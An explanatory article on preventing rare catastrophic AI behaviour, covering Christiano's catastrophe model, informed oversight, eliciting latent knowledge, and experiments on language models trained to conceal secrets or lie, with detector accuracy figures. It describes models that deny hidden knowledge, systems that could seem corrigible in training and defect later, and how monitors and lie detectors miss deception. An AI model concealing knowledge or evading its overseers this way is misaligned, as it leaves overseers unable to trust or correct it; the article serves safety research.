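# Preventing rare catastrophic behaviour in AI systems: adversarial training, verification and transparency

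## Why average-case training misses rare catastrophes

In AI safety research, a catastrophe is an outcome so bad that a system's developer will not accept it even once. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2019; first published in May 2016) gives the example of a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. Ordinary training can make a system very good on average and still leave a few such failures in place, so finding and removing them before deployment is a separate problem.

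Most of today's AI systems are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple processing units called neurons. Each connection between neurons has a strength, called a weight. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), developers first train the network on billions or trillions of examples (pre-training), then refine it on narrower material (fine-tuning). During pre-training, when the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance. Fine-tuning often uses reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

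At each of these stages the algorithm improves an average. Let $D$ stand for the distribution of training examples, meaning which examples occur and how often, and let $\ell_\theta(x)$ be the error that a network with weights $\theta$ makes on example $x$. Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\,[\ell_\theta(x)],$$

the expected error on an example drawn from $D$. A failure with probability $p$ and cost $c$ adds only $pc$ to this quantity. Suppose that a deadly situation turns up once in ten million inputs. A training run of a million examples then has about a 90 per cent chance of never containing it, in which case nothing corrects the weights for it (and a test on a million fresh examples will probably miss it too). Even when it does turn up, the cost usually has a ceiling. With rewards between 0 and 1, one fatal crash in a million episodes lowers the average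 by at most a millionth, and slightly smoother braking in all the other episodes can more than make up for that.

Average scores can hide failures that are common on particular questions. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), 34 language models answered questions from a medical benchmark called RadSaFE-200. On each of the fifteen worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error. On the very worst, all 34 answered wrongly, and 33 of the wrong answers were high-risk. A doctor who asked that question would get a wrong answer whichever of these models they used, and the model's overall score would not reveal the problem.

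The average is also taken over $D$, and the situations a system meets in use may not follow $D$. In *The Synthetic Web* (2026), language models answered questions by searching a small artificial internet. A single misleading article at the top of the search results reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, and the older o3's from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent, although all the competing evidence was still available. Newer models may well handle this particular trick better, but a score under one set of conditions predicts performance under another only as far as the two are similar.

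The usual guarantees of learning theory do not help much here because they concern regret, the total shortfall of a learner against some good reference policy (a policy is a rule that picks an action in each situation). An algorithm counts as successful if its regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, which means the average shortfall per step goes to zero. As Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, this standard permits any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rarer over time. An agent that causes $\sqrt{T}$ disasters in $T$ steps would pass, even though it causes a thousand disasters in a million steps. Plaut and colleagues instead score each step by the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, and multiply the scores to get the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. If the risk is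 one in a thousand per step, the chance of surviving a million steps is less than $10^{-400}$.

Trial and error alone cannot guarantee that a learner avoids irreversible mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) shows this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever. Nothing distinguishes the two beforehand, so an agent that has to try an action to learn about it may end up with low reward for ever. Any guarantee must therefore assume that every error is recoverable, that the agent already knows something about what is safe, or that somebody helps it.

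### Christiano's model

Christiano's model takes the last of these routes. An agent interacts with an environment over a sequence of episodes. Each episode produces a transcript $\tau$, the record of everything the agent observed and did, along with a reward $r \in [0,1]$. The agent should quickly learn to earn high reward. (Supervised learning, in which a network learns to attach the right label to an input, is the special case where a transcript holds one input and one label.)

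During training, the developer can ask a judge, which Christiano calls an oracle, whether a transcript is catastrophic. The judge could be a quality analyst who reads transcripts. The judge can evaluate any sequence of observations and actions, including invented ones, so training can begin before the agent acts in the world. The agent can also learn that an action leads to catastrophe without taking it.

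Once the agent acts in the real world, it can no longer ask an analyst to review its actions first, because a car in the middle of a manoeuvre, for example, cannot wait for the answer. If real interaction ever produces a catastrophic transcript, the algorithm has failed. Its performance is measured by the probability of catastrophic failure and, separately, by the total reward it earns if no such failure occurs. A little extra reward in a million ordinary episodes can therefore no longer offset one episode in which somebody dies.

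There is also a batch version, closer to how companies build systems today. The learner first receives many training episodes, in which errors and catastrophes do not count against it. Only its reward and probability of catastrophe at test time matter.

All this assumes that some policies never yield a catastrophic transcript "no matter what nature does". Reinforcement learning traditionally aims to match the reward of the best policy in some class $C$. Christiano aims slightly lower, to match the best policy in $C$ that never makes a catastrophic decision. This lets him make much weaker statistical assumptions than usual. The agent can stay safe even if the future does not resemble the training data, because the judge can assess situations that the data never contained.

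For a weak system, the judge may be a person. A powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so Christiano wants the judge to be a team of humans and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained. The team would also need a solution to what he calls informed oversight, the problem of judging a system that may know things its judge does not.

In the later theory from Berkeley, by Plaut and colleagues, the agent can ask a mentor for help while it is acting, and the mentor shows what they would do. The agent can also infer that an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, with more confidence the more alike the situations are. Even so, an algorithm in general either keeps asking for ever or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn in the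 ordinary setting, where mistakes do little harm, then as the run grows longer, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's and its questions become ever rarer. The 2025 paper shows that the agent can also earn high reward in an unknown environment with no resets. This set-up would suit an AI surgeon with a human doctor standing by. Where the system must act before any mentor could answer, the help has to come earlier, as it does in Christiano's model.

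### The hardening procedure

If consulting the judge cost nothing, the problem would have a simple solution. Take any algorithm $A$ that learns from experience as it goes along. Before each real episode, Christiano "hardens" it as follows:

1. Search over all possible environments, running $A$ in each one to obtain a transcript.
2. If the search finds a catastrophic transcript, add it to $A$'s training data with a reward of −1, and return to step 1.

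The real episode starts only after a complete search has found nothing. A reward of −1 is lower than any ordinary episode can yield, so a learner that seeks reward will move away from whatever it did in that transcript. The loop keeps adding examples until the agent behaves differently, even if good results elsewhere outweigh the finite penalty at first. It does this regardless of how likely the environment was, so an environment that would come up once in ten million real episodes gets as much of the training data as the learner needs.

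The loop also ends if $A$ is competent. Each pass through step 2 gives the learner an example of its own catastrophic mistake, and a competent learner needs only a limited number of examples to find the best catastrophe-free policy. The number of passes is therefore at most the time required to learn that policy, plus the number of episodes (presumably because each real episode also changes the agent and may reopen a failure). The model needs the assumption that a never-catastrophic policy exists, because otherwise step 1 would always find a catastrophic failure and the first real episode would never begin.

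The procedure is impractical because it has to search every possible environment, and the number of environments grows exponentially with the length of an episode. If a chatbot's whole environment is one message of 100 tokens (the word fragments language models read), drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{470}$ possible messages, and the judge would have to rule on the answer to each. Christiano's most obvious substitute is an adversary that looks for bad environments without trying them all, so the method is only as good as the adversary's search.

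### What the judge must look at

The assumption that some policy is safe whatever happens is stronger than it looks, as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah showed in a comment on the post. Suppose the environment can do anything computable, and the judge looks only at what the agent ends up observing. Then for any observation the judge would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. Every policy fails in that environment, so no policy is safe in all environments and the problem has no solution.

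Shah thought this problem could be solved either by limiting what the environment can do or by having a judge who takes the agent's actions into account. He suspected that such a judge would end up asking whether the actions were "knowably" going to cause something bad. In that case, he argued, the training aims at robust corrigibility rather than at "never letting a catastrophe happen". A corrigible system is, roughly, one that lets people correct it and helps them stay in control.

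Another commenter, rmoehn, objected that the post already covers this, and it largely does. The judge is given the agent's actions as well as its observations, and Christiano wants it to mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, the sort we have a right to expect it to handle. Shah replied that he knew this. He objected that the post's stated goal is to avoid catastrophes in general, while its method covers only those the agent could have foreseen, and he thought the post should list this limit as a required property of the judge. The two ended in agreement.

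Shah seems to me-free reading aside to be right about the wording, and the difference matters for what a developer can claim.

(Correction: the sentence above should read "Shah was right about the wording, and the difference matters for what a developer can claim.")

A self-driving car may hit a pedestrian because it accelerated for no reason, or because somebody fell from a footbridge in front of it. The outcome is the same, but training could have changed the car's decision only in the first case. Developers want to prevent catastrophic outcomes, but training can only prevent those that result from the system's catastrophic decisions.

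### Low stakes and high stakes

Some systems do not need this treatment. In *Low-stakes alignment*, a later post, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. We then care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects this before the losses become significant. This requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt its own training or seize resources from people.

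The formal version puts a number on "very little". Let $\rho$ be the most that any single decision can cost, $k$ the delay before the system has learned from a decision, and $T$ the number of decisions. The goal is a total utility within

$$O(\rho k \sqrt{T})$$

of what an aligned system would achieve, where $O$ means "up to a constant factor". With $k=1$ and a million decisions, that allows a loss of roughly a thousand worst-case decisions. For a system that recommends films, this is nothing. Where one decision can cost everything, the bound permits losing everything a thousand times over. The bound itself is a theorem only for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, and Christiano has only heuristic reasons to expect something like it for neural networks. He also warns that low stakes do not mean low risk, since a world that people no longer understand can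 deteriorate in a thousand small pieces.

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) make the same division in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*. In the high-stakes regime, catastrophically bad outcomes are possible and avoiding worst-case failures becomes important. Daniel Ziegler, who led the work at Redwood Research, explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, why even a perfect judge would not be enough. Consulting it may take many people or many runs of an AI system, which is impractical for every action in deployment. Yet a very intelligent system could probably cause an irrecoverable catastrophe in a few actions. Engineers measure this reliability in nines (99.9 per cent is three nines), and Ziegler wanted many more than his team had reached.

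### Malign and benign failures

In February 2018, Christiano divided failures into benign and malign. In a benign failure, the system meets a new situation it does not know how to handle and performs poorly. It may behave erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. In a malign failure, the system still behaves competently but applies its intelligence to a goal nobody intended. Christiano does not demand that a system never err on any input, which would be hopeless.

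He concentrates on malign failures for two reasons. First, they are dangerous in themselves because they systematically favour the system's unintended goals over human ones. A benign failure is more like a security hole or a human mistake, and it threatens humanity only when the situation is already dangerous. Second, he thinks malign failures are less likely and perhaps avoidable even in the worst case, though he does not think this of benign ones.

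Christiano admits that the line between incompetence and competent pursuit of the wrong thing is not crisp. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly off, the search will exploit the error, and the system will competently pursue the wrong thing. Christiano hopes that aiming for corrigible systems would sharpen the distinction, but he calls this highly speculative. Shah at first wondered whether corrigibility might make separate work on catastrophes unnecessary, since even a fairly weak corrigible agent would know enough to avoid them. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that without such work an agent could look corrigible in training and turn malign after deployment, and Shah accepted this.

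*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, draws a similar distinction. It calls harm misalignment when the system knowingly causes it against the developer's intent, and a mistake when the system does not realise that harm will follow, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line that it did not know needed maintenance. The paper leaves mistakes to standard safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, because no adversary is behind them. Its distinction depends on what the system knows, in a very broad sense that includes even an "instinctive" bias, whereas Christiano's depends on what the system's competence serves.

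There is some evidence against putting so much weight on malign failures. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked models the same questions many times, usually at least 30, and split their error into bias, the part that is the same each time, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. Across science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisier. *The Hot Mess of AI* predicts that future failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

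That would be a reason to take benign failures more seriously than Christiano does, at least where the stakes are high. We learn less from it about how rare malign failures are. Bias doesn't imply malice, since a model can make the same innocent mistake every time. The study also measures shares of the ordinary error on ordinary tasks, and a system that turned on its developers once in ten million inputs would barely change those shares.

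Christiano's 2018 post proposes three approaches to malign failures. In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for inputs that make the system fail, and the developer trains the system on those inputs. In verification, researchers look for a mathematical certificate that no input makes the system behave badly. In transparency work, they look inside the network to learn when it would fail. Christiano considered all three very difficult, but he saw no convincing reason to give up on any of them and expected to need them in combination.

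## Judging a system that knows more than its judge

Every method for finding and removing catastrophes relies on a judge who can recognise one. In Christiano's hardening loop, a catastrophic transcript that the judge passes never enters the training data, so the system keeps the behaviour that produced it. The judge can also flag harmless transcripts, and when catastrophes are rare, these false alarms far outnumber the correct ones.

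Let $p$ be the share of transcripts that are catastrophic, $d$ the chance that the judge flags a catastrophic transcript, and $f$ the chance that the judge flags a harmless one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a flagged transcript really is catastrophic is

$$\frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}.$$

Suppose that one transcript in a million is catastrophic and that the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless transcripts. Even if it misses none of the catastrophic ones, whoever checks the flagged transcripts will have to review about 10,000 harmless transcripts for each catastrophic one.

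Real detectors miss some deception. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute re-ran an earlier experiment with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. The probe was originally reported to catch at least 96 per cent of deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The researchers found an error in the code that set the alarm threshold, and after they corrected it the probe caught 73.2 per cent. If one case in a million were catastrophic and the probe did equally well on those cases, about one alarm in 13,700 would be real.

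An adversary can improve these odds by raising the share of catastrophic transcripts among those the judge sees. If one in a hundred of the transcripts it finds is catastrophic, about 42 per cent of the same probe's alarms will be real, but the probe will still miss more than a quarter of the catastrophic transcripts. Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. They may not, because judges that all lack the same fact will pass the same transcript. On the worst question in the medical benchmark RadSaFE-200, all 34 models were wrong.

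### Informed oversight

Christiano's example of a missing fact is plagiarism. A developer trains a system to write original fiction and has a judge reward each story. The system copies a chapter from an obscure novel that the judge has never read. The judge cannot search every published book, so the story earns a high reward, and training makes the system more likely to plagiarise again.

A judge may miss bad behaviour even if it is much more intelligent than the system. A system can copy from one book, for example, and the judge may have to search every book to catch it. Showing the judge everything the system saw is not enough either. A system that defends a computer network may recognise an attack in traffic logs that the judge cannot interpret, and a system that designs computers may leave a back door that the judge could find only by seeing the system's reasoning.

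Arbital's *Informed oversight* (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles on AI alignment and other subjects) describes the problem using a strong agent $B$ that oversees a weaker agent $A$. $A$ produces an output $y$ and receives the reward $B(y)$, which is meant to match the output's true value $U(y)$. If $B(y)$ is an efficient estimate of $U(y)$ relative to $A$, meaning roughly that $A$ can't predict the direction of $B$'s errors, then $A$ can do no better than to produce good work. The plagiarist can predict the direction of the judge's errors, because it knows that the judge will overrate the story.

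A judge who catches a forbidden act only occasionally can partly compensate by penalising it more heavily. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection, an idea he takes from Jeremy Bentham's theory of punishment. If plagiarism gains the system 1 unit of reward and the judge catches one case in a thousand, a penalty of more than 1,000 units means that plagiarism lowers the system's expected reward. The judge could then compare each story with a random sample of books instead of searching them all.

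False alarms limit this too. A system that plagiarises gains $g$ and expects to lose $dP$, where $P$ is the penalty, while an honest system expects to lose $fP$. Honesty pays better only if

$$P > \frac{g}{d-f},$$

and if the judge flags honest work as often as forbidden work, no penalty is large enough. For plagiarism $f$ can be close to zero, since a long matching passage is nearly proof. For most catastrophic plans nothing so conclusive exists. The scheme also assumes that the system takes the expected penalty into account. A system that learns only from the rewards it receives may plagiarise a thousand times before the first penalty arrives, and it will never receive one for books that the judge has no chance of obtaining.

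### What a better-informed judge would achieve

Christiano gives a semi-formal argument that the problem disappears if the judge knows everything relevant that the system knows. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$, and let $\mathbb{E}_J$ be the judge's expectations.

1. The judge rewards each action with its own estimate of the action's value, $r(a) = \mathbb{E}_J[U(a)]$.
2. Training has taught the system to pick the action with the higher reward. If it picks $a_1$ over $a_2$, then $r(a_1) \geq r(a_2)$.
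3. The judge therefore expects $a_1$ to be at least as good as $a_2$: $\mathbb{E}_J[U(a_1)] \geq \mathbb{E}_J[U(a_2)]$.
4. We trust the judge's beliefs over the system's, and over our own. So we too expect $a_1$ to be at least as good, and by our lights the system has chosen correctly.

Step 4 fails in the plagiarism case. If we had the system's information about the source of its story, we would agree with the system rather than the judge.

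Step 2 implicitly assumes no distribution shift, that is, that the system still chooses the better-rewarded action in the situations it meets after training. This is plausible during training, when the judge can correct a system that drifts. In deployment the system receives no further reward, and it could choose a different action in a situation unlike those it trained on. The argument shows that the rewards favour the right behaviour, but it does not cover a system that has stopped following them.

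### Epistemic dominance and ascription universality

The argument needs a precise meaning for "we trust the judge's beliefs over the system's". The definition must allow the judge to be less accurate than the system on some questions, because no judge could be more accurate on all of them. A badly informed system will sometimes guess right by luck, and even learning a true fact usually moves some of a person's other beliefs in the wrong direction.

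Christiano therefore defines the comparison from somebody's point of view. Let $\mathbb{E}$ be our expectations, $\mathbb{E}_J$ the judge's and $\mathbb{E}_S$ the system's. The judge's beliefs epistemically dominate the system's, from our point of view, if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[X \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_J, \mathbb{E}_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_J[X] \mid \Phi(\mathbb{E}_J, \mathbb{E}_S)\,\big]$$

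for every bounded quantity $X$ and every "nice" property $\Phi$. Here $\Phi$ is any piece of information about the two sets of beliefs. (A nice property is, roughly, one that is simple to state and that finitely many of their answers can establish. Without some such restriction, questions about what the judge itself will answer could lead to paradox.) In words, whatever we learn about what the two believe, our best guess about $X$ remains our best guess of the judge's opinion.

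Suppose we learn that the judge puts the chance that the story is original at 90 per cent, while the system's estimate is 2 per cent. If the judge's beliefs dominate, we still say 90 per cent, because we think the judge has already taken account of everything that led to the system's estimate. If the judge had never read the novel, we would switch to the system's estimate.

To use this definition, someone has to say what the system believes. We can ask the judge and take the answer as its belief, but we can't rely on this with a system that may be hiding something. Christiano allows any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to the system. For example, we can assume that a chess program wants to win and infer from its moves what it must think of a position. If a program outputs 1 for 113327 and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can say it knows that 113327 is prime. Different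 methods will ascribe different beliefs to the same system. Christiano doesn't try to decide which are real, and instead requires the judge to dominate them all.

It is unreasonable to ascribe knowledge to a system if the hard reasoning happens in the ascription rather than in the system. A program that answers "yes" to every question will answer "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, but it deserves no credit for the proof. It is equally unreasonable to credit a system with every logical consequence of the facts it knows, since anyone who knew the axioms of arithmetic would then count as knowing all their theorems. Christiano gives examples rather than a definition, and he calls this the least formal part of his account.

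A question-answering method is ascription universal if, for every computation $C$, the version of the method we use to judge $C$ epistemically dominates $C$ under every reasonable ascription. Christiano writes this version as $A[C]$. It has to depend on $C$ because, for any fixed judge, some computation will be too sophisticated. He hopes $A[C]$ needs to be only slightly more powerful than $C$, so that judging a system doesn't take vastly more computation than running it.

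In the idealised version, $A[C]$ depends only on how complex $C$ is, and we may assume perfect optimisation. One candidate is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. With perfect debaters, the judge hears the most important consideration without anybody having to search for it. The practical version does not assume perfect debaters, and it gives the judge the system itself as a hint. For example, the debaters might share the weights and internal activity of the network under judgement throughout its training. Researchers can then ask separately whether a procedure would be universal with perfect optimisation, and whether shared weights and tools for looking inside networks are good enough to replace perfect optimisation. Christiano doubted that any of his practical candidates would work without further ideas.

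He had some reasons to think a universal judge was possible. Suppose a computation searches for a program that predicts past data well and finds one that reasons from a few axioms, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". A judge with the same data can check that the axioms explain it, conclude that they are probably true, and follow the program's deductions. The judge's task is harder if the program instead simulates a room atom by atom. We might say the simulation knows whether the people in the room are happy, but nothing in it states this in English. The judge would have to find a hypothesis that links the atoms to the people, and test it by checking how much else it explains.

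Christiano acknowledged in discussion that even this Bayesian style of judging has a gap. A process that has always told the truth where we could check may be truthful everywhere, or it may be earning our trust in order to exploit it later. The track record is the same in both cases, so the judge must understand what goes on inside the process, though not everything about it. Fitting a line to data by machine is far easier than finding the line by hand, yet the fitted line probably contains no knowledge that we lack.

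### Objections to the definition

Dominance requires more deference to the judge than it first appears to. If $\Phi$ states only that the judge's estimate of $X$ is $x$, the formula makes our own estimate $x$, whatever we believed before. Shah has pointed out that we must give up our own opinion even though the definition was meant to compare the judge with the system. The judge must therefore know everything we know. Christiano accepts that a debate judged by Alice could not be universal from his point of view unless he thought Alice knew everything he knew. Engineers could certify a judge from their own point of view without convincing their users. Christiano regards this dependence on a point of view as a defect and hoped a better definition would remove it.

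A convincing falsehood could also satisfy the definition. The definition requires that we trust the judge, and we might trust a judge whose arguments are persuasive but wrong. This is a particular worry for procedures like debate, where optimisation selects whatever persuades. Christiano replies that we worry about AI because we expect something bad to happen, so if we don't expect any of the system's plans to get past the judge, that particular reason for worry is gone, though there may be others. That seems fair for somebody choosing what to work on next, but it is too weak for a developer who can't accept one catastrophe, because a plan we didn't expect to succeed may still succeed.

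The condition is stronger than ordinary confidence because our trust has to survive anything we could learn about what the judge and the system believe. Other evidence, such as another expert's opinion, falls outside the definition and might still change our minds. Christiano also notes that somebody who searches through enough systems will eventually find one that fools the judge. In that case, he says, the judge should dominate the whole search, not just the system it produces.

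A commenter also objected that behaviour alone doesn't settle what a system believes. A bad chess move may come from a false belief, a strange goal or a mistake in reasoning, so anyone who ascribes a belief to the system has to assume something about its goals and reasoning. Requiring the judge to dominate every reasonable ascription avoids choosing among these explanations. But it makes the definition of "reasonable" more important, and the word is left undefined. If the right interpretation were excluded as unreasonable, the judge could meet the requirement and still miss it.

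Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, found a further difficulty in *Nuances with ascription universality* (2019). He imagines a system that reasons its way to deceiving its programmers. Someone who ascribed beliefs to its internal reasoning would find the deception, so a judge who didn't know of it would fail the test. He then replaces the system with an enormous table listing the answer it would give to every input. The table does no reasoning, so there may be nothing to ascribe beliefs to. The judge therefore dominates the table easily, even though the table gives the same deceptive answers as the original system.

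No one expects to deploy a table of that size. Hubinger argues that the reasoning can happen during training, leaving only the results in the weights. This could happen through distillation, in which a developer trains one system to reproduce the outputs of a more powerful one. If the powerful system has harmful plans, the copy may carry them out without containing anything we would call a plan.

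Christiano agreed that the table is easy to dominate, but said that the judge should dominate the training process that produced it. That answers the objection to the definition but makes the judge's task much larger. A developer who could read every internal step of a finished network would still need to understand the process that shaped it, including any other AI systems that helped.

### What a system does not yet know

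Even a judge who knows everything the system knows throughout training can't guarantee good behaviour in the worst case. That knowledge lets the judge set the right rewards now, but a system that will defect next year may not yet have any belief about doing so. For example, its weights might produce good behaviour until somebody factors RSA-2048, a number far too large for anyone to factor at present. The system needn't think about the number or about deceiving anybody during training, so the judge can know everything it believes without knowing that it would defect.

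A judge looking for rare catastrophic behaviour has to ask about situations that have not yet arisen. Christiano proposed that an adversary describe such situations without constructing them in full, and called these descriptions pseudo-inputs. The judge would still need the system's knowledge to decide whether the system's behaviour in those situations was acceptable, so this method requires informed oversight as well.

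### Eliciting latent knowledge

In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that Christiano founded, made the problem more concrete and named it Eliciting Latent Knowledge. In its example, an AI system operates the doors and defences of a vault that holds a diamond, and people watch through cameras. The system predicts what the cameras will show after each possible sequence of actions, and its operators choose sequences after which the diamond appears safe.

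Now suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera. The people watching still see what looks like a diamond. The system may have predicted both the theft and the picture, since both help it predict what the camera will show. So the network may already contain the information that the diamond is gone, and the operators need a way to extract it.

The obvious method is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about the vault, by rewarding it for matching the right answers that people write down in cases they can check. But two different reporters would do equally well in this training. One translates what the system's internal model represents about the diamond, and the other predicts what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ when somebody has tampered with the cameras, but match whenever people judge the scene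 correctly. That includes every case with a correct label, so more examples that people can check will not distinguish the two reporters.

A system can mislead its judge without intending to deceive anyone. A reporter that imitates human judgement may be easier to learn than one that reports what the system knows. If it is, ordinary training will produce a system that tells its judge what the judge already believes, even when the judge is wrong.

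### Experiments on withheld knowledge

An experimenter needs to know the truth to score the answers, so nobody can test the vault problem in its full form. Researchers instead use models that demonstrably contain some piece of information but leave it out of their answers.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying it. One gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed instructions hidden in a simple code, and the third answered as though it knew the user's gender. A smaller model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret. The auditor was weaker than the model it examined, as a human judge might one day be, but it was told what kind of secret to look for. In the gender test, it chose between only two answers.

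When the auditor asked directly, the model mostly refused. The auditor did far better by writing the opening of the model's answer, such as "My secret is:", and letting the model finish the sentence. Letting the model write the user's side of the conversation also worked. With these methods the auditor succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the coded instructions and on gender. The methods worked poorly on the secret word because training had strongly suppressed that English word, and asking for it in another language improved the results.

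Methods that read the network's internal activity also helped the auditor in most of the tests, but by less. A model can refuse a question without calling up the secret, which leaves little trace of it in the activity. A test can also make these methods look better than they are. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without mixing ordinary conversations into the data. This biased the models' activity so strongly towards the secret that the internal methods looked unrealistically effective on the secret word.

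All three secrets came from a single round of fine-tuning, so they may be easier to elicit than anything a model learns over months of training. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies a more natural case, Chinese language models whose developers train them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts, such as those about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge.

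The researchers had another model write 960 questions on twelve sensitive topics and kept the hundred that Qwen3-32B, one of the Chinese models, answered least accurately. They used ten to tune their methods and ninety to test them. To establish the right answers, they collected over 1,500 facts from an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check them. They then tried to get the facts from two Qwen3 models with techniques that contained no information about the topics.

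The smaller of the two models revealed 26 per cent of the facts over ten ordinary answers to each question. After training on examples of general honesty, unrelated to the censored topics, it revealed 73 per cent. Giving the models sixteen unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real one also helped, as did removing the usual conversation format and having the model continue a plain text. These last two techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. None of the techniques eliminated the false answers.

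The models also became more truthful when they were trained on ordinary chat examples or when their context was filled with random conversations, so part of the gain did not come from targeting honesty. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that some of their best techniques work by damaging the model's ability to conceal. An auditor may not mind why a model tells the truth. But the censorship in these models may have been rather shallow, so the results are weaker evidence about models whose concealment is harder to disrupt.

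The same study found lie detection surprisingly easy. The researchers showed a censored model its own answer as though another model had written it, and asked whether the answer was accurate. The model did almost as well at this as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking for a confession was less reliable. The smaller Qwen3 model confessed more often after true answers than after false ones.

*Did you lie?* reports a much less encouraging result. Cooney and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it to be false. A model trained to say that the sky is green is not necessarily lying, because it may have come to believe this or may repeat it by reflex. They examined seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to hide things, and found little evidence that most of these models believed the opposite of what they said. Success or failure at detecting "lies" in such models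 is therefore hard to interpret.

Thirteen newly trained models each state a hidden belief in their written reasoning, where a reader can check it, but deny it in their answers. One of them believes that the user is a woman. It uses feminine endings when asked to translate a sentence about the user's trip to a bakery into French. When asked for the user's gender, it reasons that it should deny knowing, then says it has no information.

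The researchers measured four detectors by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 0.5. Across 31 models prompted to lie, each detector tended to do better on more capable models. The detectors that use internal activity or word probabilities had median scores of 0.81 to 0.85 on the base models behind the 13 new liars, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the trained liars themselves. The best of these detectors was a probe used with a follow-up question about whether the model had lied. A judge that read the model's reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in their reasoning.

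The two studies differ in what the judge needed to find out. The censored models had to classify a statement about history as accurate or inaccurate, which an uncensored model could have done without them. In *Did you lie?* the hidden fact concerned the model's own behaviour or its private assumptions about the user, and its makers had trained it to deny this when asked. This is closer to the case that matters for preventing catastrophes, where no second model can supply the answer.

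Even 0.82 is far too low given the base rates. A detector with that score that made both kinds of error equally often would raise about 180,000 false alarms per million honest answers. Cooney and colleagues think current detectors may still be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that none can support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal" with 95 per cent confidence. Even that claim would not rule out the goal, since they think a model could probably have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. They did not train any of their models to evade the detectors.

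Better experiments will run into a circular problem. To prove that a model holds a hidden belief, researchers need some way to detect the belief, so they can only build tests from lies that some existing method can detect. The tests would leave out any belief that no existing method can reveal.

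## Measuring how often a rare failure occurs

Suppose a developer has a judge that recognises every catastrophe. The developer can then run the system many times before release and count the failures. If failures are rare, the count will usually be zero, and the developer needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

If the system fails with probability $p$ on each run and the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ runs are all clean is $(1-p)^n$. This falls to 5 per cent when

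$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $(1-p)^n$ is close to $e^{-pn}$, and $e^{-3}$ is close to 0.05. Statisticians call $3/n$ the 95 per cent upper bound. If the true rate were any higher, a clean test would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. After 10,000 clean runs the bound is 3 in 10,000, and over a billion uses that rate would mean 300,000 failures. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the clean runs do not establish this. To bring the bound down to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean runs.

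Few tests come near that size. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If the judge catches only a share $d$ of the failures, the bound rises to $3/(dn)$.

The bound also assumes that test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in deployment. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the test, the bound is at most ten times higher. But the test gives no bound for kinds of input it could never have contained. It also gives no bound for a system that recognises tests and behaves differently in them, which a later section discusses.

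In 2026, OpenAI paused access to a model trained for long-running tasks after it failed, during limited internal use, in new ways that existing evaluations had not captured (*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). The company then built new evaluations from those failures and concluded that an evaluation should match real use in the length of its runs as well as in its inputs. An agent that works for a thousand steps has far more chances to do harm than one that works for ten, so a clean record on short runs doesn't show that long runs are safe.

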